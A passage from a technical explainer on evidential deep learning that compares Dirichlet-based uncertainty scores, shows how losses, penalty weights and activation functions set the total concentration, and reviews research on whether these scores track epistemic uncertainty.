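h = ln Γ(α_1) + … + ln Γ(α_K) − ln Γ(α_0) + (α_0 − K) ψ(α_0) − Σ_k (α_k − 1) ψ(α_k)

The differential entropy h is highest for the flat Dirichlet, where every term except −ln Γ(α_0) vanishes and h = −ln (K − 1)!, which is −0.69 for three classes and −12.8 for ten. Negative values are normal, because h is an average of −ln(density) and a density can exceed 1. Only the order of the values matters, so −12.8 indicates more uncertainty than −25.

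### When the scores agree and when they reverse

If the mean stays fixed and every α_k is at least 1, then as α_0 grows, max α_k also rises, while vacuity, mutual information, the variances and differential entropy fall. All these scores therefore give the same uncertainty ranking in this case.

With different means the ranking can change. The following Dirichlets all have ten classes, and a list such as (5, …, 5) means ten equal parameters:

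| Concentration parameters | α_0 | Vacuity | Mutual information | Sum of variances | Largest α_k | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, …, 1) | 10 | 1.000 | 0.374 | 0.0818 | 1 | −12.8 |
| (41, 1, …, 1) | 50 | 0.200 | 0.076 | 0.0064 | 41 | −26.2 |
| (37, 1, …, 1) | 46 | 0.217 | 0.083 | 0.0074 | 37 | −25.5 |
| (5, …, 5) | 50 | 0.200 | 0.087 | 0.0176 | 5 | −17.0 |
| (20, …, 20) | 200 | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.0045 | 20 | −22.7 |

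Vacuity and mutual information rank the uncertainty of (37, 1, …, 1) and (5, …, 5) in opposite orders. Vacuity is higher for the first, 0.217 against 0.200, because its total evidence is 36 and the second's is 40. Mutual information is higher for the second, 0.087 against 0.083, as are the other three scores in the table.

Rearranging the closed form for mutual information shows why:

mutual information = [c(α_1) + … + c(α_K) − c(α_0)] / α_0, where c(x) = x · (ψ(x + 1) − ln x)

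The function c rises from 0.423 at x = 1 towards 0.5 for large x. A class with no evidence has a parameter of 1 and contributes 0.423 to the bracket, while a class with a parameter of 5 contributes 0.483. The nine classes with no evidence in (37, 1, …, 1) make its bracket smaller, which more than offsets its smaller α_0.

With ten classes and every α_k at least 1, the bracket in the formula lies between 3.74 and 4.5, so vacuity and mutual information can rank two inputs in opposite orders only if their total concentrations differ by less than about 20%. The approximation (K − 1)/(2(α_0 + 1)) depends only on α_0, so it cannot show these reversals.

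Both rankings are valid because vacuity and mutual information measure different things. In the example of the bag of coloured balls, vacuity depends on how many balls we have drawn, and mutual information is how much we expect to learn from the next one. After 36 draws of a single colour, another ball of that colour is by far the most likely outcome, and we would learn little from it.

Differential entropy and max α_k are harder to defend as epistemic scores. Both assign more uncertainty to (20, …, 20) than to (37, 1, …, 1), although the first has about five times as much evidence (190 against 36). They respond to ambiguity between classes, so a classifier using them to flag unfamiliar inputs would also flag familiar but blurred photographs.

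How often this matters depends on the network. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* compares four scores on the same trained models, including the highest predicted probability, which doesn't require a Dirichlet. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the OOD images were photographs of house numbers. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with 0.5 as chance.

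| Score | Standard method | Re-EDL |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted probability | 0.849 | 0.897 |
| Vacuity | 0.850 | 0.922 |
| Mutual information | 0.850 | 0.922 |
| Differential entropy | 0.849 | 0.918 |

The four scores are interchangeable for the standard method because its training loss penalizes evidence for wrong classes, so nearly all the evidence goes to one class. On test images, the average evidence was 283 for the correct class and 1.7 for all the others together. If all the evidence E goes to one class, the Dirichlet parameters are (E + 1, 1, …, 1) and every score depends only on E, so all four produce the same ranking. Re-EDL drops the penalty, and its networks gave the wrong classes an average evidence of 32. The scores then produce different rankings, and the highest probability performs worst.

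The differences were larger when training data were scarce. With ten classes and one training image per class, the standard method's area under the precision–recall curve was 59.2 using the highest probability and 67.8 using vacuity. With five classes, the highest probability did better, at 66.8 against 65.4 for vacuity.

### The number of classes must match

Vacuity is the number of classes K divided by the total concentration, which is harmless as long as K is the same for every input. With language models fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions, K varies because datasets differ in the number of answer options. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, shows how large the resulting error can be. For a question with four options and a total concentration of 8, vacuity is 0.5, but software that assumes five options and keeps the same total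 reports 0.625.

This has happened in published work. The code for one method scored ordinary questions with four options and its three main OOD datasets with five. Only one of those datasets has five options, and 99.5% of the questions in the other two have four. When McNamara reran the code with four options throughout, the standard method's AUROC on one of those two fell from 0.855 to 0.546, close to chance. The error seems to have started in an older codebase and spread to at least two later ones. Comparisons between methods within each of those papers still hold because all the methods used the same setting, but the absolute values do not.

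McNamara also ran a controlled version in her own implementation. Adding one class with no evidence to the OOD questions alone raised the AUROC from 0.581 to 0.851, and adding four raised it to 0.926. Adding the same number of empty classes to every question left it at exactly 0.581, because m extra empty classes turn a vacuity of u into u(K + m)/(K + mu), which preserves the order. Not all of the OOD detection was an artefact, since the AUROC for mathematics questions, which differed much more from the training data, only fell from 0.952 to 0.898 when the number of options matched.

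### Traps in the notation

Vacuity is a share of belief only if every α_k is at least its prior value, which is 1 in the standard set-up. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Approximation of Subjective Logic Operators* (2018) states the mapping from Dirichlets to opinions for parameters above 1. Networks with α_k = exp(z_k) can violate this condition. For the output α = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the vacuity K/α_0 is 10, and the belief formula gives −3 for each class. These four numbers still add up to 1, so checking the sum does not reveal the error. Hofman and colleagues avoid the problem by treating exp(z_k) as evidence and adding 1 to get α_k.

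A tuned prior weight can cause the same error. In the first version of their method, Chen and colleagues changed W but still computed vacuity as K/S. At zero evidence, this gives 1.25 when W/K is 0.8 and 10 when W/K is 0.1. The later version uses W/S, which gives 1 in both cases. The two formulas rank inputs identically, so the difference affects only thresholds and comparisons of magnitude.

Ulmer and colleagues write the vacuity of the standard method as K / Σ(α_k + 1), which is right only if α_k means evidence. If it means the concentration parameter, as elsewhere in their survey, the formula adds 1 twice. The flat Dirichlet then gets a vacuity of 0.5 instead of 1, and with K = 10, the Dirichlet (41, 1, …, 1) gets 10/60 ≈ 0.167 instead of 10/50 = 0.2.

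The meaning of α_0 also varies between papers. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) it is the vector of prior parameters, and the total concentration is S. In *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) it is the sum of the prior parameters, and vacuity is K/(α_0 + ν), where ν is the evidence that the network adds. Using the total concentration for α_0 in this formula counts the evidence twice, which gives 10/90 = 0.11 in the example with evidence of 40. The meaning of λ varies too. In Re-EDL it is W/K, but in many other papers it is the regularisation weight, which sets how strongly training pulls the output towards the flat Dirichlet.

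Software often reports vacuity and total uncertainty side by side, but vacuity is a fraction and total uncertainty is in nats, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. For a flat Dirichlet over ten classes, total uncertainty is 2.303 nats and vacuity is 1. Their difference, 1.303, is not the expected entropy, which is 1.929 nats. Expected entropy equals total uncertainty minus mutual information.

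α_0 and max α_k measure confidence, so code that expects an uncertainty score needs their negative or reciprocal. With the wrong sign, an AUROC of 0.92 becomes 0.08. An AUROC far below 0.5 can mean that the model is more confident on unfamiliar inputs, but it is worth checking first whether the score is reversed.

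## How does training set the size of the concentration parameters?

Every epistemic score in the previous section depends on the total concentration α_0, which the training labels don't specify. A label gives the correct class but not how narrow the Dirichlet should be. The trained value of α_0 therefore depends heavily on the designer's choice of loss function, the weight of any penalty, and the activation function that turns logits into evidence.

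### Three losses for a labelled example

Sensoy and colleagues derived three losses, and most later work uses one of them. As before, y is the correct class and m_k = α_k/α_0 is the mean probability of class k.

marginal likelihood loss = ln α_0 − ln α_y

expected cross-entropy = ψ(α_0) − ψ(α_y)

expected squared error = (1 − m_y)² + Σ_(k≠y) m_k² + Σ_k m_k (1 − m_k) / (α_0 + 1)

The first loss averages the probability of the right class over the Dirichlet, which gives m_y, and then takes the negative logarithm. The second takes the logarithm before averaging, so it uses the formula for E[ln p_k] from the derivation of expected entropy. The third averages the squared distance between a drawn probability vector and the label vector, which has a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. This average equals the squared error of the mean plus the sum of the variances.

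The blurred photograph, which is equally often a cat, a dog or a fox, shows how they differ. These are the losses for three outputs with the same mean. By symmetry, each is the same for all three labels.

| Loss | (1, 1, 1) | (10, 10, 10) | (100, 100, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Expected cross-entropy | 1.500 | 1.133 | 1.102 |
| Expected squared error | 0.833 | 0.688 | 0.669 |

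The marginal likelihood loss depends only on the Dirichlet mean, so multiplying every concentration parameter by ten leaves it unchanged. It therefore does not distinguish strong evidence for even odds from a lack of evidence. With α_k = exp(z_k), it is the softmax cross-entropy of the first section, which leaves α_0 undetermined. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) calls any loss evaluated at the Dirichlet mean a "plug-in" loss.

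The added 1 in α_k = e_k + 1 changes this slightly, because the loss now raises α_0 on clear images, though only as a by-product of raising the right class's probability. With ten classes, the parameters of the nine wrong classes can't fall below 1, so a probability of 0.99 for the right class requires (891, 1, …, 1), with a total of 900. If the minimum were 0.1, as in the Re-EDL variant for handwritten digits, (89.1, 0.1, …, 0.1) would be enough, with a total of 90. Vacuity, computed with the matching prior weight, is 0.011 in both cases. Whenever all the evidence goes to one class, vacuity equals K(1 − m_y)/(K − 1), a decreasing linear function of the highest predicted probability, m_y.

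For a fixed mean, expected cross-entropy always decreases as α_0 grows. The negative logarithm is convex, so its average over the Dirichlet is larger than its value at the mean. The gap is roughly 1/(2α_y) − 1/(2α_0) and closes as the Dirichlet narrows, so the network can always lower the loss by scaling up all the concentration parameters. There is therefore no finite optimum, and in the limit the Dirichlet shrinks to a single point.

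The incentive fades quickly, though. Going from (10, 10, 10) to (100, 100, 100) lowers the loss by 0.031, and all further growth lowers it by only another 0.003. Without a penalty, the final α_0 therefore probably depends on training settings like the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). Hayta and colleagues prove that the gap between an expected loss and its plug-in version shrinks in proportion to 1/(α_0 + 1) for a broad class of smooth losses. On a dataset of spoken commands, they got about the same accuracy from both versions.

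The variance term in the squared error has the same effect, since it falls as α_0 rises. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* removes this term, arguing that it pushes the Dirichlet towards a point and can worsen overconfidence. Sensoy and colleagues, however, proved that for every class the variance term is smaller than the error term whenever all parameters are at least 1, so fitting the labels takes priority.

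They chose squared error because the other two losses gave excessively high belief masses and less stable results in their experiments. But squared error has done worse on harder problems. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, trained the same network with each loss on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With exponential evidence, test accuracy was 43% for squared error and 76% for both of the others. They attribute the gap to the squared error's upper limit of 2. When the right answer is class 2, an output of (28, 1, 1) has a squared error of 1.81, little more than twice the 0.83 for (1, 1, 1), the output with no evidence for any class. Expected cross-entropy is 3.96 for the same mistake and has no upper limit.

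### The penalty on wrong evidence

Since nothing in these losses keeps α_0 small, most methods add a term that does. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) describes the purpose as preventing overconfidence and "uncontrolled growth" in the total concentration. Sensoy and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the flat Dirichlet, with one modification. Before computing it, they replace the right class's parameter by 1:

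penalty = λ_t · KL( Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) ), where α̃_y = 1 and α̃_k = α_k for every other class

The KL term therefore doesn't penalize evidence for the correct class. For the output (28, 1, 1), it is 0 if the label is class 1 and 4.11 nats if the label is class 2. Its weight λ_t rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs. Sensoy and colleagues increase the weight gradually because a network trained with the full penalty from the start could converge to the flat Dirichlet for examples it hasn't yet learned to classify.

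For a clear image, this set-up still has no finite optimum, because evidence for the right class carries no penalty and adding more always reduces the squared error a little. This fits the results in the previous section, where the standard method assigned nearly all its evidence to the right class.

The effect is the opposite for the blurred photograph. Whichever label comes up, the evidence for the other two classes counts as wrong. The output (10, 10, 10) has a KL term of 2.20, for a total loss of 2.89 at full weight, compared with 0.83 for the flat Dirichlet. Among outputs with three equal parameters, the loss is lowest at about (1.08, 1.08, 1.08), where the vacuity is 0.93. Training at full weight therefore pushes the output for the blurred photograph towards the one that should be reserved for the teapot. Sensoy and colleagues intended something like this, since they wanted the total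 evidence to shrink to zero for any example that the network can't classify correctly. But it removes the distinction between these two cases, which was the reason for using a second-order distribution.

Lowering the weight λ from 1 to 0.01 raises the best output with equal parameters to about (15, 15, 15) and reduces vacuity from 0.93 to 0.07. Hofman and colleagues set λ to 1.0 for CIFAR-10, phased in over 100 epochs, and to 0.01 for ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes), phased in over five. A given vacuity will therefore not mean the same thing in the two models, even though the method has the same name.

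Pandey and Yu list two penalties that replace the KL divergence. One is the sum of the evidence for wrong classes, and the other is the sum of the belief masses for wrong classes. The second never exceeds 1, however bad the mistake. Some methods penalise the total concentration directly.

### The optimum in closed form

If the penalty covers the whole Dirichlet, with no exemption for the right class, and the data term is expected cross-entropy, one can work out exactly what training aims at. The loss is

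ψ(α_0) − ψ(α_y) + λ · KL( Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) )

Suppose the true label probabilities for some input are η_1 to η_K. The blurred photograph has η = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and a clear one has η = (1, 0, 0). Averaging the loss over the labels, and writing E for the average over vectors p drawn from the network's Dirichlet, gives

−Σ_k η_k E[ln p_k] + λ E[ln Dir(p | α)] + constant

The constant comes from the flat density, which is the same everywhere. Taking λ outside and gathering the logarithms,

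λ · E[ ln Dir(p | α) − ln( p_1^(η_1/λ) · … · p_K^(η_K/λ) ) ] + constant

The product in the second logarithm has the form of a Dirichlet density, in which the exponent of p_k is α_k − 1. So it is, up to its normalising factor, the density of a Dirichlet with parameters 1 + η_k/λ. The whole expression is then λ times the KL divergence between the network's Dirichlet and that one, plus a constant. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the optimum is

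α_k = 1 + η_k/λ and α_0 = K + 1/λ

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved this as a special case of a more general theorem. The total concentration at the optimum doesn't depend on the input, because the η_k always add up to 1. Nor does it depend on how many examples the network saw. It depends on the number of classes and on λ. For ten classes and a perfectly clear image, the optimum looks like this:

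| λ | α_0 | Vacuity | Probability of the right class | Expected entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.909 | 0.182 | 1.929 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 1.487 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.091 | 0.918 | 0.428 |
| 0.001 | 1,010 | 0.010 | 0.991 | 0.067 |

The vacuity column would be the same for a blurred image. Choosing λ therefore sets the "epistemic uncertainty" of a well-trained model before it sees any data. The other columns depend on λ too. With λ = 1, an image that is certainly a cat gets a probability of only 18% for cat. Its expected entropy is 1.929 nats, exactly the value for the flat Dirichlet, even though its label has no randomness. Someone who wants usable probabilities has to pick a small λ, which by itself makes vacuity small.

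In terms of the bag of coloured balls, the optimum is the flat Dirichlet updated on 1/λ draws whose colours match the true proportions. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* derives the same loss with a Bayesian argument. It takes the posterior after one observed label, counts that label as τ observations, and fits the network's Dirichlet to the result. The penalty weight is then λ = 1/τ.

Unlike real counts, the learned concentration parameters don't add up across training examples. If n training images were identical, Bayes' rule would add their n labels to a single prior. The loss above applies the prior penalty once per image, so the n labels are averaged instead. Matching the Bayesian answer would require λ = 1/n, but n varies across the input space, so no fixed λ can match it everywhere.

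The formula describes a population optimum, which assumes unlimited data, a network flexible enough to output any function of the input, and training that finds the global minimum. Real networks only approximate this optimum. The next section covers how closely they do so and how the scores change as data accumulate. The formula also holds only for inputs that the training distribution covers. Training never evaluates the loss on other inputs, so the network's outputs there are extrapolations, and any OOD detection by these models has to come from them. The formula does not cover the squared-error loss either. Shen and colleagues show that squared error with a penalty on the whole Dirichlet also has a fixed target, but one with no closed form. Their theorem does not cover the penalty of Sensoy and colleagues, which exempts the correct class.

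Several methods with different justifications share this optimum. Belief Matching uses exactly the loss above, derived from variational inference. Posterior Networks and the later form of Prior Networks look different at first but have the same optimum.

### Prior Networks: targets set by hand

Malinin and Gales supplied the missing information by explicitly choosing the target Dirichlets. A Prior Network trains on two datasets. For ordinary images, the target is a sharp Dirichlet near the corner of the right class. For images from an outlier dataset, it is the flat Dirichlet. In the 2018 version, the designer picks the sharp target's total concentration. The mean of that target gives each wrong class a small probability, because the loss is hard to optimise when the mean is 1 for one class and 0 for the rest.

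*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) simplified the targets. The target concentration is β + 1 for the correct class and 1 for every other class, with β = 100 for ordinary images and β = 0 for outliers. The paper also reversed the direction of the KL divergence between network and target, an important change.

The 2018 loss was the forward divergence, KL(target ‖ network). If a blurred photograph is sometimes labelled cat, sometimes dog and sometimes fox, the network has to fit three sharp Dirichlets at once, each in a different corner. The forward divergence is large when the network puts little density where a target has a lot, so the best single Dirichlet puts density in all three corners. For three classes and β = 100, matching the average logarithms of the class probabilities gives me an optimum of about (0.22, 0.22, 0.22). Its total concentration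 is 0.66, although each target has a total of 103.

Under this output, the blurred photograph has a mutual information of 0.66 nats, compared with 0.27 for an outlier with the flat Dirichlet, so the familiar image is wrongly scored as the less familiar of the two. Malinin and Gales found the same problem on artificial data with three overlapping classes, where mutual information was higher along the class boundaries than outside the training region. Accuracy was also lower with the forward loss, which gave an error rate of 14.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary softmax network.

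The reverse divergence, KL(network ‖ target), averages the targets' parameters instead. The blurred photograph then gets (34.3, 34.3, 34.3), which adds up to the intended total of 103. Training with this loss gave an error rate of 7.5% on CIFAR-10. By the derivation above, the loss is minimized at α_k = 1 + βη_k, so β corresponds to 1/λ. With ten classes and β = 100, the total is 110 and vacuity is 0.091, as in the third row of the table. So on ordinary images, the total concentration is still a constant that the designer chose.

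The outlier dataset does add something that the other losses lack. Suppose an input could have come from either dataset, and let w be the share of the total loss weight at that input that belongs to the ordinary data. The same averaging gives

α_0 = K + βw

With ten classes, an input that is equally likely under both datasets gets a total concentration α_0 of 60. Here α_0 does reflect how familiar an input is, but only relative to the outliers the designer collected.

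*Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) criticizes the dependence on out-of-distribution (OOD) data in training. Practitioners often have no OOD data at training time, and no finite dataset can represent everything outside the training distribution. On inputs that resemble neither the training data nor the OOD data, the concentration parameters can take any value, however high. The total evidence over the input space can also exceed the number of training examples by any factor, so it is a poor count of those examples.

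### Posterior Networks: counts from densities

Charpentier and colleagues propose to tie the evidence to actual counts. A Posterior Network has an encoder, which turns the input into a short vector z, and a separate density model for each class, which says how common vectors near z are among the training examples of that class. The density models are normalising flows, which build a complicated density from a simple one through a series of invertible steps. The parameters are

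α_k = 1 + N_k · p(z | k)

where N_k is the number of training examples of class k. A probability density must integrate to 1, so the evidence for class k, added up over the whole space of z, is exactly N_k. Charpentier and colleagues call this a certainty budget. High density near the training examples forces low density elsewhere, and far from all of them the output returns to the flat Dirichlet, with no outlier dataset needed.

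Multiplying N_k by the density at z is better motivated than using an unconstrained output, but the resulting evidence is not quite a count, because a density has units. If N_k is 5,000 and the density at z is 0.02, the evidence is 100. If a six-dimensional z-space is stretched by a factor of two in every direction, the same image has a density 64 times lower and evidence of about 1.6, although the data have not changed. The budget also limits only the total evidence across z-space, so an encoder that squeezes all the examples of one class into a tiny region can give every one of them enormous evidence.

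The loss encourages that. It is expected cross-entropy minus 10⁻⁵ times the Dirichlet's differential entropy. The KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet equals the negative differential entropy minus the constant ln (K − 1)!, so this is the loss derived above with λ = 10⁻⁵. For ten classes, its optimum is a total concentration of 100,010. Charpentier and colleagues report that the results were fairly insensitive to the weight, which suggests that the form of the density model accounts for much of the limit on concentration in practice.

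Whether OOD images land in the empty regions depends on the encoder. Shen and colleagues trained a Posterior Network with a two-dimensional z and plotted where the encoder placed images. The density model assigned high uncertainty to the empty regions, as designed, but the encoder mapped OOD images to the same places as the training images.

### The activation function

So far the argument has treated α as something the optimiser can set freely. In fact it moves the logits, and the activation function sits between the two. For the marginal likelihood loss, the gradient with respect to the logit of class k is

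(1/α_0 − y_k/α_k) · (slope of the activation function at z_k)

where y_k is 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise. The slope is 0 for ReLU when the logit is negative, e^z / (1 + e^z) for Softplus, and e^z for the exponential. All three vanish, or nearly vanish, where the evidence does.

Suppose there are ten classes and all the logits are −5, so the network reports almost no evidence. The gradient on the correct class's logit is −0.9 for a softmax classifier, but −0.006 for an evidential classifier with exponential evidence, about 150 times weaker. Softplus gives almost the same gradient as the exponential, and ReLU gives exactly 0. Pandey and Yu call this the zero-evidence region and prove that the gradient vanishes there for all three losses. The network therefore learns very little from training examples for which it reports almost no evidence, even though they are labeled.

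The penalty on wrong evidence can't help an image leave the zero-evidence region, because it never raises the evidence for the right class. It also tends to push badly classified examples towards that region. Training on other examples still changes the shared weights and can move an image out, but the image's own label contributes nothing.

Pandey and Yu showed the effect with just four handwritten digits. A softmax network soon fitted all of them. An evidential network with ReLU and squared error got two right, gave the other two zero evidence after a few steps, and stayed there. On CIFAR-100, the choice of activation function changed test accuracy (in percent) a great deal:

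| Loss | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential with extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 31.5 | 15.7 | 43.0 | 75.7 |
| Expected cross-entropy | 68.6 | 74.4 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| Marginal likelihood | 61.3 | 74.5 | 76.1 | 76.4 |

Their remedy is the extra term in the last column, which subtracts vacuity times the logarithm of the correct class's evidence from the loss, treating vacuity as a constant. With exponential evidence, this adds a gradient of exactly −vacuity to the correct class's logit. The added gradient is −1 when there is no evidence and shrinks toward zero as evidence accumulates.

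The term also makes the concentration parameters much larger. With the marginal likelihood loss and a penalty weight of 1, Pandey and Yu counted how many of the 50,000 training images had an average evidence per class of at most 0.01, which means a vacuity of at least 0.99. The count was 50,000 for ReLU, 48,318 for the exponential, 29,483 for Softplus and 30 with the extra term. With the term, almost half of the images had an average evidence above 1, and so a vacuity below 0.5, although the network had seen no more data.

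Pandey and Yu recommend the exponential because it has the largest slope for negative logits. At logit z, its slope is 1 + e^z times that of Softplus. This ratio is 2 at a logit of 0 but only 1.007 at −5, so the advantage nearly disappears deep in the zero-evidence region. The counts above don't show this advantage either. The exponential's better accuracy may come more from its behavior at positive logits.

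The choice of evidence function makes a large difference when the network is confidently wrong. Suppose a wrong class has a logit of 10 and the other nine classes have logits of 0. With Softplus, the wrong class has evidence of about 10 and the gradient pushing it down is 0.04. With the exponential, its evidence is about 22,000 and the gradient is 0.999, almost the same as with softmax. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) show in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* that with ReLU or Softplus the gradient on a wrong class can never exceed 1/K, or 0.01 for a hundred classes. Networks with these functions therefore need the penalty on wrong evidence to correct confident mistakes, whereas networks with the exponential can correct them through the main loss.

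The exponential's outputs can grow so fast that training becomes harder. Pandey and colleagues propose a hybrid that equals e^z for negative logits and z + 1 for positive ones, so a logit of 10 gives evidence of 11 instead of about 22,000. The slope is 1 for positive logits, as with ReLU, so the main loss again corrects confident mistakes only weakly. Pandey and colleagues also rewrite the extra term as vacuity times the correct class's logit, which works with any activation function, and switch it off once that logit is positive.

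## Does the score fall as the model learns more?

More data reduces epistemic uncertainty by definition, so one way to check an epistemic score is to add data and see whether the score falls. The optimum in the last section, α_0 = K + 1/λ, suggests that the score won't fall, but that formula assumes unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network.

### Two tests on a coin

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) turns this check into two requirements. Both apply to a learner that sees N labels for the same input, like N tosses of one coin, and picks the second-order distribution with the lowest total loss. First, the learner's uncertainty, averaged over the samples it might see, should never rise as N grows and should fall at some point. Second, the distribution should shrink to a single point at the true label probabilities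 as N goes to infinity.

Bayes' rule meets both requirements. Starting from the flat Dirichlet (1, 1), N tosses give a total concentration of N + 2 and a vacuity of 2/(N + 2), which is 0.167 after 10 tosses, 0.020 after 100 and 0.0002 after 10,000. With expected cross-entropy, a penalty on the whole Dirichlet and λ = 0.01, the observed frequencies replace the true probabilities in the optimum, so the total is 2 + 1/λ = 102 and the vacuity is 0.020 for every N. This matches Bayes' rule only when N = 100. The vacuity is about an eighth of the Bayesian value after 10 tosses and about a hundred times the Bayesian value after 10,000.

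Bengs and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, any convex loss averaged over the second-order distribution is minimized when that distribution is concentrated at a single point. This holds at every sample size N, even after one toss. With a penalty, they argue that a large weight λ stops the distribution from shrinking to a point as N goes to infinity, and that a small λ still gives a single point at every N.

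Shen and colleagues found that both proofs about the penalty wrongly treat the differential entropy of a single point as 0, when it is minus infinity. Once this is corrected, the claim about small λ fails, because the penalty for a single point is infinite for any λ above zero. The claim about large λ becomes stronger. With the cross-entropy loss, the distribution does not shrink to a point for any positive λ, however many tosses there are.

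The simulation in the 2022 paper seems at first to contradict this. Bengs and colleagues tossed a simulated fair coin, minimised a penalised squared error and measured the entropy of the best second-order distribution. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into 1,000 bins, so the entropy runs from 0 bits for a single bin to 9.97 bits for the flat distribution. These are averages over ten runs:

| λ | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
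|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 6.53 | 4.87 | 3.44 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 8.19 | 6.43 | 4.94 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 9.68 | 8.19 | 6.53 | 4.87 |

The uncertainty falls along each row. But the paper's loss has one penalty per toss, so N cancels out of the optimum and only the observed frequency remains. The numbers fit a different loss, with one penalty for the whole sample, whose optimum is close to a normal distribution with variance λ/(2N). The entropy of that distribution is 8.19, 6.53 and 4.87 bits when N/λ is 100, 1,000 and 10,000, as in the table. The simulation therefore appears to describe a loss that passes both tests, and it doesn't illustrate the theorems.

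The two versions differ because a per-example loss depends on one prediction and one label, not on the sample size. A nearly flat prediction is sensible after two tosses and absurd after 10,000, but its loss is the same. Bengs and colleagues consider making λ shrink as N grows, but object that something outside the learner would still control its uncertainty. This objection seems too strong for a coin, since λ = 1/N gives exactly the Bayesian answer. It is more convincing for a network, which has no single N.

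### Why labels cannot reveal the spread

A better loss might help. For ordinary probability predictions, a loss is a proper scoring rule if a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting their true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, which is why softmax training can recover class probabilities. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss does the same for second-order distributions.

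A short calculation shows that no strictly proper one exists. Suppose the forecaster's belief about the class probabilities is a Dirichlet with mean m, and the forecaster reports some second-order distribution R. According to the belief, the next label is class k with probability m_k, whatever the spread of the Dirichlet. The expected loss is therefore

m_1 · L(R, 1) + … + m_K · L(R, K)

and the belief enters only through its mean. The beliefs (1, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 10) have the same mean, so any given report has the same expected loss under both. No loss can make (1, 1, 1) the only best report for the teapot and (10, 10, 10) the only best report for the blurred photograph.

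Bengs and colleagues reach their result less directly, through two theorems with conditions on the loss. Their classification theorem rules out even losses that are proper but not strictly proper, if the loss is almost continuous and is lower exactly when the predicted mean gives the right class more probability. This is too strong. With two classes, the squared error (1 − m_y)² of the predicted mean meets both conditions and is proper, because its expected value is lowest at the true mean. It is not strictly proper, because it ignores the spread. Their main conclusion, that no strictly proper loss exists, still holds by the calculation above.

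They attribute the failure to training that compares a distribution over probability vectors with a label. The natural comparison would be with observed probability vectors, but such observations can't exist because each input has only one true vector. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which then affects the learner's uncertainty estimates.

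Shen and colleagues point out that this argument covers only losses that compare a second-order prediction with a label. A network can still learn a sensible target distribution constructed by other means if it minimises the KL divergence from that target, but then the difficulty is choosing the target.

### Retraining as a yardstick

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose a target that doesn't need a prior. It is the distribution of predictions an ordinary probabilistic classifier would give for an input if it were retrained many times, each time on a fresh dataset of N examples from the same source. They call this the reference distribution. It is wide where the prediction depends heavily on which examples are in the training set.

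They don't claim this is the true epistemic uncertainty. The reference depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser, so it is a standard only for evidential networks of the same design. It also measures only how much the retrained networks disagree, so it is narrow and wrong if they all make the same mistake.

Three theorems compare the reference with what evidential training produces. They treat the two ways of averaging from the last section separately, and the first two theorems omit the penalty.

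- If the loss uses the Dirichlet mean, as the marginal likelihood loss does, many Dirichlets achieve the same minimum. The uncertainty of the trained model is then arbitrary.
- If the loss is an average over the Dirichlet and the network is flexible enough, one of the minimisers puts all its probability on a single point for every training input. The reference is never this narrow with limited data.
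- With a penalty for departing from a fixed distribution, such as the flat Dirichlet, there is always some λ and some input for which the prediction differs from the reference.

The proof of the third theorem rewrites the penalty as a constraint. Minimising the loss plus λ times the total penalty is equivalent to minimising the loss alone while keeping the total penalty below a limit t, which λ determines. Jürgens and colleagues call this an "uncertainty budget" for the training set, though it is more precisely a limit on confidence, because the penalty grows as the Dirichlets narrow.

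As stated, the theorem shows only that some λ fails, which leaves open whether a well-chosen λ could succeed. Shen and colleagues note that their formula for the optimum shows more than the theorem does. It gives the target for every λ, and the target doesn't change with N, whereas the reference does.

Jürgens and colleagues tested all this on a problem with one input x and two classes. The true probability of class 1 is

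θ(x) = 0.5 + 0.4 sin 2πx

and the training inputs come only from the interval 0 to 0.5, where θ(x) lies between 0.5 and 0.9. They evaluated the models on the whole interval from 0 to 1, so half of it had no training data. All the networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. For N = 100, 500 and 1,000, the researchers drew 100 training sets, trained an ordinary classifier on each and used the spread of predictions as the reference.

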